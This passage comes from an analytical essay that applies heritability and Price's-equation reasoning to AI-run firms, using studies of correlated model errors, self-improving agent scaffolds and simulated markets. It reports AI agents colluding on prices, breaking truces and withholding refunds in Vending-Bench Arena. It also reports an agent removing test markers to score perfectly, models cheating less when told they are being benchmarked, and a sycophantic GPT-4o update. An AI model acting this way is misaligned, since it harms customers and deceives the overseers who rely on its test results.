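In the experiment, models also gave more diverse answers when the temperature was raised or when they were told to list many valid answers and pick one at random. These methods increase variation between runs, which is enough if two cafés only need different menus, but a successor that repeats the random procedure will get a new result. Giving the models personas based on the human participants also lowered agreement. This is closer to a stable difference between firms, because a firm could keep the persona's text in its instructions.

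Naming a city is very different from choosing a menu. An agent in a real market can see what its competitor sells and change its own menu in response, whereas participants in the experiment chose without knowing their partner's answer. Communication could therefore make firms differ more than these figures suggest, and it could also let them agree to divide the market.

### Evidence on models from different providers

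Counting providers doesn't measure how similarly their models behave. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports how often models make the same mistake. The study covered 71 models on HELM, a Stanford leaderboard, using 14,042 multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. When two models both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked randomly among the three wrong answers. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

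After controlling for accuracy, two models from the same company were 2.2 percentage points more likely to share a mistake on HELM than two models from different companies. On the larger leaderboard, they were 6.6 points more likely to do so after controlling for accuracy and other characteristics. Accuracy mattered more on HELM, where the rate of shared mistakes was about 5.5 points higher for each standard deviation by which either model exceeded the average accuracy. The most accurate models tended to make the same mistakes even when they came from different companies.

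Kim and colleagues then simulated up to 20 employers, each of which used a randomly chosen model to rank job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 employers, about 20% of applicants received no interviews. If the rankings had been unrelated, only about 0.3% (0.75²⁰) would have received none, so using different models did not make the employers' decisions independent. Part of the gap reflects the applicants, because the employers all recruited for the same job and 20 human recruiters would also have agreed that some candidates were unsuitable.

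Financial decisions produced a similar pattern but a different result on providers. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 64 trading scenarios that varied the gap between an asset's price and its underlying value, the recent price trend, volatility and analysts' opinions. They averaged each model's five responses to each scenario and subtracted the part of its trading explained by the price gap. They then calculated the correlation between what remained for each of the 21 pairs of models, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means the two are unrelated.

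More capable pairs had higher correlations, but sharing a provider made no statistically significant difference (p = 0.39, or 0.28 with another measure of capability).

Ross and colleagues use a formula that also applies to firms. If N agents each have variance σ² in their behaviour and an average correlation of ρ, their combined average has a variance of (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ². The first term shrinks as the population grows, but ρσ² remains because it represents movements that all the agents make together. Ross and colleagues estimated ρσ² at 0.010, compared with a variance of 0.021 for a single model, which implies a correlation of about 0.5. Roughly half of the variation in trading was therefore shared across the models, and selection could act only on the other half, which distinguished one model from another.

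The two studies may not conflict over providers. *Correlated Errors* had 2,485 pairs of models on HELM and more than 60,000 on the larger leaderboard, enough to detect a small effect. The trading study had 21 pairs, few of which could share a provider, and the pairs were not independent because each model appeared in six of them. Its p-value of 0.39 is therefore weak evidence for any conclusion about providers. *Correlated Errors* also found no significant effect of a shared company on the résumé task, where it had only 20 models.

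The choice of models probably matters too. Leaderboards include closely related models from the same company, which share mistakes. Two of Meta's Llama models, one of which contained the other's language model, gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time. A company's effect on a leaderboard may therefore come largely from reusing the same weights. The tasks also differ, because a multiple-choice question allows only a few wrong answers while a trader can buy or sell any amount.

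The trading study took the mean of five responses, which removes much of the run-to-run variation and makes models look more alike than they would in single decisions. This is the right method for comparing the models' typical behaviour, but a real firm makes each decision once, so its record will contain the random variation that averaging removes.

Agreement between AI agents can depend on the situation they face. In *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), 50 AI agents in a simulated freight market hired haulage companies every day for 30 days. On the first day, the most common first choice was the same company for agents on GPT, Claude and Gemini, and it attracted up to 76% of requests. The simulated market, not the model, determined which company this was. A fixed scoring formula without AI also sent most of the business to a few companies, so the agents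 may simply have recognised a good offer.

The models began to differ as the market developed. When agents could choose from more than about ten companies, business became much more concentrated for two of the three providers' models, but not for Claude. Even so, dividing the agents among all three providers had no clearly detectable effect on concentration. Real differences between models can have little effect on a market in which prices and capacity limits constrain everyone.

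The clearest contrasts in business conduct come from Vending-Bench Arena, where several agents run competing machines at the same location. They can email one another, trade and make agreements, but each is scored on its own balance. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), agents running on Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 began to coordinate prices once they learned they would be competing. The GPT agent proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Across all runs, Claude Opus 5 broke 11 truces, GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. Refunds differed even more. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 paid customers $8.54 in refunds over six runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won.

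A count of eleven broken truces against one is not enough to show that the models differ in how readily they break truces, because a model that joined more truces had more to break. The agents also reacted to one another, so a single quarrel could have led to several broken truces in the same run. To measure this tendency, an assessor would need the number of truces each model joined in each run, and preferably runs against different opponents.

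Two models from the same provider can also behave differently in the Arena. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 competed against Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 and was the only one to initiate price collusion. In other Andon Labs simulations, it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs. Recording only the provider would have hidden the difference between the two Claude models, and running Fable 5 only once could have missed its tendency to form cartels.

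The studies of shared mistakes and the Arena contests are compatible, because models can agree about facts and forecasts but differ over whether to keep a promise. Every provider tries to train its model to give the right answer to a quiz question, but a model's generosity with refunds depends partly on its provider's judgement about good behaviour, and the owner's instructions may not mention refunds. The variance split for one trait is therefore a poor guide to the split for another, and an assessor should repeat the measurement for each trait that might affect survival.

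### Choosing a fair baseline

A claim that models are too alike assumes a baseline for how alike they should be. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) argues that this baseline is a choice and can determine the result. The criticism applies directly to *Correlated Errors*, which Nikhil Garg also co-authored.

Suppose two unrelated models each answer half of a set of questions correctly. If every question is equally hard, they will both be right 25% of the time and both wrong 25% of the time, so they will match on 50% of the questions. But if half of the questions are easy, with a 90% chance of a correct answer, and half are hard, with a 10% chance, the models will match on 82% of them (0.9² + 0.1²). A researcher who ignored difficulty would mistake the extra matches for a sign of monoculture.

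To allow for item difficulty, Jo and colleagues used item response theory, a method from educational testing. It gives the probability that model j answers item i correctly as Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ), where θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ reflects how easy the item is, aᵢ is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ converts the sum into a probability. When they applied this method to both leaderboards in *Correlated Errors*, the excess correlations shrank substantially, and some turned slightly negative.

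This does not show that the models are independent, because the method estimates difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model misses a question because they all learned from the same faulty web page, the method will classify the question as hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the models hardly seemed correlated, and their similarity appeared only as models from other companies were added. Monoculture is therefore hardest to measure among the most similar models. Jo and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement.

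On the leaderboard of mostly open models, they found two clusters that matched the models' origins better than their accuracy or subject strengths, which they take as evidence of some real monoculture. On HELM, they could not tell whether the models were independent or similar in a way too widespread to detect. They advise researchers to justify in advance what the baseline may explain, try several reasonable baselines, and investigate any disagreement among the results.

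The same problem affects studies of forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. He measured each error as the forecast minus the outcome, scored 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and found an average correlation of 0.77 between the models' errors. This is weaker evidence of shared blind spots than it appears, because both errors in each pair contain the same outcome and would be correlated even if the forecasts were unrelated. If half of the events happened and two people picked random numbers between 0 and 1 as their forecasts, their errors would have a correlation of 0.75.

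For natural selection among firms, the variance split avoids part of this difficulty. If coffee prices rise and every café raises its prices by 5%, the shared response adds nothing to the variance among them. The assessor should put all the firms through the same situations and compare each firm's response with the average for that situation. A shared reaction to an obvious opportunity, such as the popular haulier in the freight market, then doesn't count as a difference between firms.

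A fair baseline for firms would have a lower and an upper reference point. The lower one is how much reruns of a single firm differ, since firms on the same model have stable differences only if they differ by more than that. The upper one is how much human managers differ when running the same simulated businesses, which shows how much variety the situations allow. Real human cafés would be a worse comparison because they also differ in rent, location and wealth. In the naming experiment, the 14% agreement rate among people showed that the questions allowed far more variety than the models' answers had. Without the human answers, a reader might have thought the models agreed because some cities and colours are obvious choices.

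The situations should be sampled from decisions that such firms really face, including many with no right answer. A test mainly of arithmetic and stock-keeping would make competent firms look identical, while a test of naming new drinks would reward random variety. The assessor should choose the sample before seeing the results.

The comparison should include only firms that compete with one another. In the invented example, stable firm differences make up 0.65% of the variance among all six firms. But if only the three firms on model A served a particular town, and chance affected them as much as it did the others, stable differences would account for 0.67 of the total variance of 2.67 among them, or 25%. Both percentages are correct, but an assessor who reported only the figure for all six would conclude that the firms' own layers hardly mattered, although in that town those layers would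 be the only possible source of lasting differences.

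## Testing whether successor firms inherit the differences

A lasting difference between two firms matters to natural selection only if their successors have it too. Biologists test for inheritance by comparing offspring with their parents. The same method works for firms if the assessor knows which firm each successor came from.

### The parent-offspring test

The assessor measures a trait in each parent firm and later in its successor, plots the successor's value against the parent's, and fits a straight line through the points. Because each successor has a single parent, the slope of the line estimates heritability. If the slope is 1, the successors of a firm 10 points above average are expected to be 10 points above average too. If it is 0, the parent's value does not help predict the successor's. The slope equals the covariance of the two values (the average product of their distances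 from their own averages) divided by the variance of the parents' values.

In the invented example of six firms and their cash reserves, stable differences made up a quarter of the variance within each model, and chance made up the rest. Suppose each firm sets up one successor, which keeps the parent's model and copies all its stable differences but has its own luck. A firm 2 points above its model's average will then have a successor expected to be only half a point above that average.

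| Firm (invented example) | Parent keeps | Successor keeps, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, first firm | 38% | 39.5% |
| Model A, second firm | 40% | 40% |
| Model A, third firm | 42% | 40.5% |
| Model B, first firm | 58% | 59.5% |
| Model B, second firm | 60% | 60% |
| Model B, third firm | 62% | 60.5% |

Across all six firms, the products of the distances add up to 604 and the parents' squared distances add up to 616, so the slope is 604/616, or 0.98. For the three firms on model A, the sums are 2 and 8, so the slope is 0.25. Model B gives the same result.

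The main error is to use the first slope to predict what selection will do among firms on one model. Suppose the three firms on model A are the only ones serving a town, two of them fail, and copies of the firm that kept 42% replace them. Based on a slope of 0.98, we would expect the copies to keep almost 42%, but they will average 40.5%. The slope over all six firms is also nearly useless for detecting whether successors inherit anything from the firm-specific layer. If successors kept their parent's model and copied nothing else, that slope would still be 0.97, while the slope within each model would fall to zero.

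Animal breeders would make the same mistake if they measured the heritability of height across Great Danes and Chihuahuas together. Height would seem almost perfectly heritable, but that would not help someone who owned only Chihuahuas and wanted to breed taller ones.

Six firms are far too few for this test. If the true slope within a model is 0.25, the assessor needs roughly 60 pairs of parents and successors on that model before the estimate is likely to be twice its standard error. Averaging nine reruns of each parent would remove most of the chance variation from the parents' values and raise the slope in the example from 0.25 to 0.75, making an inherited difference much easier to detect. But competition acts on the one history each firm has, including its luck, so 0.25 is still the right figure for predicting the effect of selection.

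### Comparing firms in a common garden

Successor firms can resemble their parents because they share the same circumstances, just as a plant and its offspring can resemble each other because they grow in the same soil. Botanists check for this with a common garden, where they grow seeds from different places in one plot. Differences in soil then cannot explain any differences that remain among the plants.

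For firms, the equivalent of a common garden experiment is to place every successor in a market with the same customers, suppliers, prices and dates. A simulation such as Vending-Bench could provide this market. Copies of a café that benefited from being beside a railway station would lose that advantage in the simulation.

A wealthy parent firm can also give its successor more money or a list of loyal customers, much as a well-fed plant produces larger seeds. Botanists often control for this by growing a generation in the garden before measuring anything. Similarly, an assessor can give all the successors equal opening balances, let them set up their own successors, and measure that second generation.

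The assessor should run the comparison twice. In the first run, each firm keeps its own model, and in the second, all the firms use the same one. A difference that appears only in the first run comes from the models, while one that persists in the second comes from the firms' own layers. The second run is worth repeating with each model in turn, because an instruction that makes one model cautious may have no effect on another.

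A common garden can also hide real differences. Two firms with opposite instructions about price wars will behave identically in a market that never has one. Every firm should therefore face the same range of conditions, and that range should include the situations in which firms succeed or fail.

### Inheriting the choice of provider

The slope of 0.98 is correct, but it measures something different, which is how closely successors resemble the firms they copy. A firm on model A tends to have successors that also keep about 40% of their profit, because the code they copy includes the setting that names the model. Differences between models can therefore be heritable among firms even though no firm controls what those differences are.

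If every firm on model A went out of business because it kept small reserves, the average reserve would rise from 50% to 60% and stay there as long as the survivors' successors kept model B. That change would satisfy all of Lewontin's conditions.

This kind of heritability depends on how often successors keep their predecessors' model. If half kept it and the other half picked A or B at random, the slope over all six firms would fall from 0.98 to 0.49. If every successor adopted the same new model, that slope would fall below 0.01 in one generation, although the slope within each group could remain 0.25 if the firms' instructions worked equally well on the new model.

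OpenRouter customers tend to upgrade within one provider's range. If AI-run firms did the same, successors would be more likely to inherit a parent's provider than its particular model. But if all firms followed Andon Labs' policy of switching to the best model available, an assessor would soon be unable to predict a successor's choice from its parent's.

### Scaffolds that evolve while the model stays fixed

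Evidence that selection can build on differences in scaffolds comes mostly from coding agents. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a system in which agents write their successors by modifying their own code, while the underlying model stays the same. The system tests each change, whereas the Gödel machine it is named after is a theoretical AI that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help.

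The system begins with an archive containing one simple agent, with one tool for running commands and another for viewing and editing files. In each of 80 rounds, the system picks a parent from the archive. It is more likely to pick agents with high scores and few children, but it can pick any agent. The parent studies the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature, and writes it into a copy of its code. The system then tests the new agent and adds it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

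On SWE-bench, a set of real problems from Python software projects, the best agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had added tools for viewing files by line and making precise edits. They had also learned to attempt a problem several times and have a model choose the best solution.

During the Polyglot run, the system tested agents on only 50 tasks. The best agent scored 38.0% on those tasks but 30.7% on the full benchmark. Greater difficulty doesn't explain the drop, since the original agent scored about 14% on both. When an agent is picked for its high score, some of that score probably comes from luck or a good match with the particular tasks, so parents' results overstate what successors will inherit.

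Zhang and colleagues compared the system with two restricted versions. In one, the original agent made all the modifications, so improvements in later agents could not improve the modification process, and progress soon tapered off. In the other, there was no archive and the system always modified the latest working agent, so a bad change held back every later agent. The full system outperformed both. The second comparison is more relevant to selection because the restricted version keeps inheritance and modification but removes nearly all choice among parents. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their parents, and a system that kept only immediate improvements would have discarded them.

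Zhang and colleagues also ran the original and final scaffolds on models that had played no part in the SWE-bench run.

| Model running the agent | Original scaffold | Final scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, used during the run | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |

A successor that copied the scaffold and switched models would have kept an advantage of 10 points with o3-mini or 40.5 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The three models scored within 4 points of one another on the original scaffold but differed by up to 26.5 points on the final one. The effects of model and scaffold are not additive here, although the variance split assumes they are, so an assessor should test combinations of the two.

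Newer models have given similar results. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system from Weco AI that rewrites an agent for machine-learning research. Over eight days, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.7 proposed 99 rewrites of an agent running on Gemini 3 Flash. AIDE² graded each rewrite on data the agent could not see and accepted it only if it beat the best so far. The seven it accepted raised the grade from 0.703 to 0.778. Two further runs accepted two and four rewrites.

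The final agent also beat the original on four benchmarks that had not influenced the run, and matched or exceeded an agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. On one of these benchmarks, a set of programming-contest problems, Gemini 3 Flash with the final scaffold scored 1,858, higher than the 1,796 scored by Claude Fable 5, a stronger and much more expensive model, with the original scaffold. Some of the gap came from one design flaw, because 48 runs with the original scaffold had ended early when their prompts outgrew the context window. On a set of machine-learning competitions, the final scaffold made no clear difference to Fable 5's results.

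AIDE² also changed a trait it had not selected for. Srikanth and colleagues measured how often agents wrote code that ran fast in an isolated test but lost most of the speedup, or crashed, in real use. The rate fell from 55% to 32% over the run, though they measured it on only 38 cases. Some inherited changes had no effect. The final agent had a rule for avoiding solutions with a lucky high score, but when Srikanth and colleagues replayed its runs, the rule had never altered a choice. Firms that copy a successful parent's files will probably inherit useless rules too, so an assessor should not assume that everything survivors share helped them survive.

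Two other experiments suggest that a scaffold keeps much of its advantage when the model changes, but not reliably. *MemoHarness* (2026) reports that a harness (a scaffold and its instructions) developed with GPT-5.3-Codex raised the scores of six other models by 3.8 to 23.3 percentage points. In *HarnessCompass* (2026), a harness developed with GPT-5.4 raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score by 3.8 points overall but lowered it by 10.5 and 4.5 points on two of the software projects in the test.

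### What a fixed test leaves out

In these experiments, researchers decided what counted as success and made sure that successful agents had successors, but a market doesn't guarantee either. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive also keeps every working agent available as a parent, whereas a bankrupt firm can have no more successors unless someone saves its files.

Some self-improving AI systems reward the ability to produce good descendants. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by the performance of a clade (an ancestor and its descendants). A market rewards a firm for its descendants' success only if someone who owns a share in those descendants acts on that success.

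A fixed test also presents the same problems to every generation, while a firm's rivals can respond to what it does. *TransHarness* (2026) warns that gains on the tasks used to guide a search may not carry over to new ones, and that some earlier projects reported results on the same tasks they had used for the search. In *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026), two methods that had learned from one benchmark did worse on another than the unmodified agent, and used 11% to 29% more tokens. One of them added a playbook of lessons to the agent's instructions. Similarly, a successor firm that opened in a new town could inherit its parent's playbook perfectly and be worse off than without it.

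Another difficulty is that agents in these experiments read their own records and try to fix what went wrong, rather than changing at random, so a lineage can improve without selection among lineages. Their fixes can also be mistaken. In *VERSE* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), an AI optimiser revised both another agent's scaffold and its own working methods. When it could not try out its changes first, it wrote untested lessons into its own files, and no later version of the scaffold beat the original on the tasks used to choose among them. When it could run drafts before submitting them, the final scaffold solved 41.1% of new tasks. The original scaffold scored 34.0% in one evaluation and 31.8% in another, so a 2-point gap between a parent and its successor could easily be noise. Each set-up also had only one full run.

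The experiments are therefore good evidence that scaffolds can carry heritable differences, and that these differences can accumulate under strong, consistent selection. They show little about how often a market would select among firms so consistently.

### Strategies passed between agents in the donor game

In an earlier experiment, *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) tested whether agents pass on social behaviour. Groups of 12 agents played a donor game. In each round, one agent in each pair could give up some of its resources, and the other received twice that amount. Agents could see some of their partner's past behaviour but never met the same partner again. They could all grow rich if everyone gave generously, but each agent was better off in the short run keeping its resources.

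Each agent wrote a one-sentence strategy before playing. After 12 rounds, the richer half survived, and six new agents wrote their strategies after reading the survivors'. This continued for ten generations. Every agent in a run used the same model, and Vallinder and Hughes completed five runs with each of three models.

The outcome depended heavily on the model. Average wealth rose over the generations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, declined with GPT-4o, and showed little lasting improvement with Gemini 1.5 Flash. In the best run for each model, the average share donated rose by 4.35% per generation for Claude and 1.23% for Gemini, and fell by 1.65% for GPT-4o.

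But the five Claude runs also differed from one another. Cooperation took hold in three of them, where the first generation had donated 50%, 53% and 54% on average. It failed in the other two, where the first generation had donated 44% and 47%. All the agents had started with the same model and prompts, so the initial differences came from the randomness of the model's output. The agents wrote these differences into their strategies, which later generations could read and build on. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that cooperation may collapse below some threshold of initial generosity. Five runs are too few to establish a threshold, particularly one proposed after seeing the results.

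In the experiment, every new agent in a generation read the same six strategies, so there were no differences among parents to compare with differences among offspring. A test of inheritance therefore has to compare whole runs, which makes the sample very small.

It is also unclear why the models diverged. Vallinder and Hughes noticed that new Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. The models may have had a bias that affected each new strategy, in which case wealth could have risen or fallen even if selection had little effect. To find out, they propose comparing new agents' strategies against a fixed background population, a kind of common-garden experiment.

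### Copied memory and the pull of the model's defaults

The donor game shows how a chance event can become heritable, and an AI-run firm's memory can have the same effect. If a firm on model A happens to keep 42% of its profit and records that figure as its policy, a successor will inherit the figure if it receives the notes and follows them, but not if it starts with a blank memory.

If copied notes passed on half of each chance difference in the example of six firms, the slope within a model would rise from 0.25 to 0.63, and the successor of the firm that kept 42% would keep 41.25% on average instead of 40.5%. The slope over all six firms would rise only from 0.98 to 0.99. An assessor can measure the effect of copying by making two sets of successors from the same parents, one with the parents' memories and one without, and comparing them in a common garden.

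Copied memory would therefore give firms on one model a steady supply of heritable variation, even if they all began with the same files, though not all of it would be useful. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that if an attacker plants false information in an agent's memory, the agent's descendants can inherit it directly. The false information can spread without helping them survive, as long as they keep copying the file.

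The model's defaults work against inheritance of the differences. An agent may summarise its notes when they become too long, or rewrite the instructions for a successor. Each time, the model may replace something unusual with what it would normally have written. This could explain the apparent bias of new agents in the donor game, though nobody has shown that it does.

To distinguish the pull of the model's defaults from luck, the assessor has to follow lineages for several generations. If a parent differs from its successors only by chance, the drop happens once. The successors of the firm that kept 42% average 40.5%, and if they copy their files exactly, their own successors will also average 40.5%. But if every generation rewrites its instructions and loses a fifth of the remaining distance from the model's default of 40%, the half-point difference will shrink to 0.16 of a point after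 five rewrites. A test with only parents and their immediate successors could miss this decline.

Firms could prevent the loss by copying their files exactly, which costs almost nothing. Heritability therefore depends partly on whether firms give their successors the original files or an agent's summary of them.

### Inherited learning compared with selection alone

Firms that learn and pass on what they learn can improve much faster than selection alone would allow. Biologists call the inheritance of acquired traits Lamarckian and contrast it with Darwinian evolution, in which selection works on inherited differences that individuals cannot alter. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares the two in a mathematical model.

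Lo and Zhao's population contains two lineages. The environment changes so that the best behaviour, a number between 0 and 1, moves from 0.40 to 0.60. One individual in 10,000 already has the new value, and the rest have the old one. Lo and Zhao measure how much growth the population loses because its average behaviour is not the best one, and count the generations until that loss falls to 1% of its initial level.

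Selection alone takes about 145 generations. The better lineage grows about 8% faster per generation on average, so it needs about 114 generations to become as common as the other and about 30 more to displace it. With inherited learning, the worse lineage also closes a tenth of the remaining gap in each generation, so the population needs only about 22 generations. By then, the gap has shrunk to a tenth of its original size (0.9²² ≈ 0.1), and the loss, which is roughly proportional to the square of the gap, has shrunk to a hundredth. If agents can also generate a variant of their behaviour before learning in each generation, the population needs only about six generations.

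Learning also weakens selection, because the worse lineage becomes more like the better one as it improves, which leaves selection less difference to act on. Most of the improvement then happens within lineages rather than through one replacing another. An assessor can distinguish the two processes by recording each lineage's trait and its share of the population, since selection alone changes the shares but not the traits.

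These results assume that learning always moves in the right direction, and even then learning beats selection in the long run only if it closes more than about 7.8% of the gap per generation. *Lamarckian Inheritance in Dynamic Environments* (de Bruin, Glette and Ellefsen, 2026) finds that the better form of inheritance depends on whether successive environments demand conflicting behaviour and whether individuals can anticipate the change. In one of its examples, the direction of the goal reverses every generation. Similarly, what a parent firm learned about summer demand could harm a successor that opens in winter, unless the successor can tell which season it is.

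Lo and Zhao also examine what happens if agents learn towards the wrong target, as they might if a firm judged itself by a poor measure of performance. In their example from practice, a descendant in the Darwin Gödel Machine was supposed to stop inventing results from tools it had not used, but it achieved a perfect score by removing the markers the test used to detect the problem. In the mathematical model, more search brings the lineage to the wrong behaviour sooner. Selection acts on actual growth and not on the measure, so it can still correct the population, but only if some lineage has kept the right behaviour. The correction is slow when the wrong target is close to the right one.

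### The claim that AI lacks heritable variation

Kruijssen (2026), in *Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution*, states that "heritable variation is not naturally present in modern AI systems." If that were true of AI-run firms, selection among them could not change anything. His reasons are that many AI models are single entities, which cannot generate variation by themselves, and that groups of models trained towards the same goal tend to converge. He proposes making small random changes to the models' coefficients, the numbers that determine their output, and letting these changes accumulate. In simulations of simple prediction problems, the altered group contained the best model after about 80% of changes in the environment.

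The claim is reasonable for the weights of a single rented model, which are identical for every firm that uses it, but it is too broad for AI systems in general. The Darwin Gödel Machine and AIDE² produced inherited differences in code without changing the weights, and the donor game produced differences in written strategies. Models can also form lineages. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) treats models as a Darwinian population in which a parent has descendants through fine-tuning or training a new model on its output.

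Kruijssen's argument about convergence is harder to dismiss, because firms that pursue the same goal may also converge in the layers they control. In the weather-forecasting test of AIDE², two versions of the agent from different stages of the run made the same kind of changes to a forecasting program in every trial, with nearly identical results, whereas the original agent's results had varied widely. If there is one clearly best way to run a vending machine, capable agents may all find it. The heritable differences among their firms would then shrink, even though successors could still inherit them.

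## Separating provider updates from selection among firms

Suppose an observer finds that AI-run firms keep larger reserves than they did a year ago. Firms with large reserves may have left more successors, or a provider may have changed its model. In 1970, the geneticist George Price published an equation that helps to separate these possibilities. It splits the change in a population's average trait into a part that depends on which members leave successors and a part that depends on how successors differ from their parents:

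mean(w)·Δmean(z) = Cov(w,z) + E(w·Δz)

Here z is a firm's trait, such as the percentage of profit it keeps in reserve, and w is the number of successors it leaves. Mean(w) is the average number of successors per firm, and Δmean(z) is the change in the average trait from parents to successors. Cov(w,z), the covariance of w and z, is positive if firms with high trait values tend to leave more successors. For each firm, Δz is its successors' average trait value minus its own. E(w·Δz), often called the transmission term, is the average of w times Δz across all firms in the parent generation, so a firm with no successors adds nothing to it.

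### The six firms without an update

In the invented example, three firms on model A keep 38%, 40% and 42% of their profit in reserve, and three on model B keep 58%, 60% and 62%. Suppose, among the firms on each model, the one with the smallest reserve leaves no successor, the middle one leaves one, and the one with the largest reserve leaves two. The firms average one successor each, so mean(w) is 1.

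If the six successors matched their parents exactly, they would keep 40%, 42%, 42%, 60%, 62% and 62%, an average of 51.33%. The parents' average was 50%, so the covariance term is 1.33 points. But successors inherit only a quarter of a parent's distance from its model's average. The two successors of the firm that kept 42% will average 40.5%, and those of the firm that kept 62% will average 60.5%. Four of the six successors therefore fall an average of 1.5 points short of their parents, which makes the transmission term −1 point. Adding the two terms shows that selection raises the average by 0.33 points.

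The breeders' rule gives the same answer, since a heritability of 0.25 times a gap of 1.33 is 0.33. An assessor who used the slope of 0.98 for all six firms would have predicted a rise of 1.31 points, about four times too high.

Price's equation is an identity, so it holds for any set of figures and can't show why some firms left more successors. The covariance would still be 1.33 if large reserves had no effect on survival and the two most successful firms just had the best locations.

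### An update to model A

Now suppose model A's provider releases an update between the two generations that makes every firm using the model keep 10 percentage points less of its profit. The successors on model A keep 30%, 30.5% and 30.5% on average, while those on model B are unaffected. The update lowers the average of all six by 5 points, so the net change is −4.67 points, from 50% to 45.33%.

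The covariance term is still 1.33, because the same parents left the same numbers of successors. The transmission term has fallen from −1 to −6. Someone who saw only the fall in average reserves would conclude that competition favoured small reserves, even though the firms with the largest reserves on each model left the most successors.

The update changed either the firms' inheritance or their environment, depending on whether the assessor counts the foundation model as part of the firm. If the model is part of the firm, the successors differ from their parents because they received a different model, and the 5 points belong in the transmission term. If the model is part of the environment, the inherited trait is what a firm would keep when running a given version of the model. The assessor would then measure parents and successors on the same version and find a rise of 0.33 points, the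 same as without the update.

Both methods are legitimate. Measuring every generation on the same model version isolates what firms pass on, while measuring each generation on the version it used shows what creditors and customers experience. But when parents are measured on the old version and successors on the new one, it is wrong to attribute the whole difference to selection.

The update also affects later selection, whichever method the assessor uses. If the three original firms on model A had received it, the gap between the two models' averages would have grown from 20 points to 30, and the variance between models from 100 to 225. If large reserves help firms survive, the firms on model A would have become more likely to fail even though their files had not changed. An update that raised reserves on model A by 20 points would have closed the gap. Total variance would have dropped from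 102.67 to 2.67, and selection could have acted only on differences between firms on the same model.

### Updates that change which firms do best

An update that changes every firm's reserve by the same amount preserves their order, but firms rarely have identical scaffolds and instructions, and some may suit the new version better than others. Suppose the update to model A lowers the first firm's reserve from 38% to 36%, the second's from 40% to 30% and the third's from 42% to 24%. The average fall is still 10 points, but the order has reversed. If large reserves still aid survival, the third firm's instructions, which had helped it produce two successors, are now the worst of the three.

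Such effects can be large. In Zhang and colleagues' work on evolved agents, three models that scored almost equally on one scaffold were up to 26.5 points apart on another. Ordinary settings can matter too. Andon Labs found that Claude Opus 4.8 ran its simulated vending business much better at "High" reasoning effort than at "Max". At "Max", the model used about five times as many reasoning tokens and had to condense its history more than twice as often, so it probably forgot more. Andon Labs reported that the effort setting made little difference with Claude Fable 5. Two firms that differed only in this setting would therefore have performed very differently on Opus 4.8 but almost identically on Fable 5.

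A line of text can also have little effect on one version of a model and a large effect on the next. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a test designed to tempt models into taking shortcuts, run with and without a sentence stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Adding the sentence reduced Fable 5.1's rate of cheating by 4 points, from 57% to 53%, and Fable 5.2's by 27 points, from 34% to 7%. peralice calls the research, which took a couple of days, very tentative. She chose this sentence because an earlier experiment had made it look especially revealing, so a typical instruction probably has a smaller effect.

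Anthropic warned developers that instructions written for earlier models are often too prescriptive for Fable 5 and suggested removing some of them, as quoted in thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. A firm with a long, detailed rulebook might therefore lose its lead over a firm with a short one, even if the details had produced that lead. Willison (2026) describes developers whose highly autonomous way of building a game had worked with Fable 5 and 5.1 but worked less well with Opus 5.5. When they asked GPT-6 Astra to make fixes after a security review, it switched off every feature to secure the product.

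The assessor can detect re-ranking by correlating the firms' values before and after an update. In the invented example, the correlation on model A is 1 if every firm drops by 10 points and −1 if the order reverses. Real correlations will be closer to zero because of chance. Even two runs of the same firms on the same version would correlate at only about 0.25 in the example, because chance accounts for three-quarters of the variance within each model. The assessor should therefore average several reruns of each firm on each version before comparing the versions.

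### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed poor ideas and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to restore the previous version three days later. It explained afterwards that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the signal that had limited sycophancy. Its automated tests and user trials had looked good, although some of its expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off.

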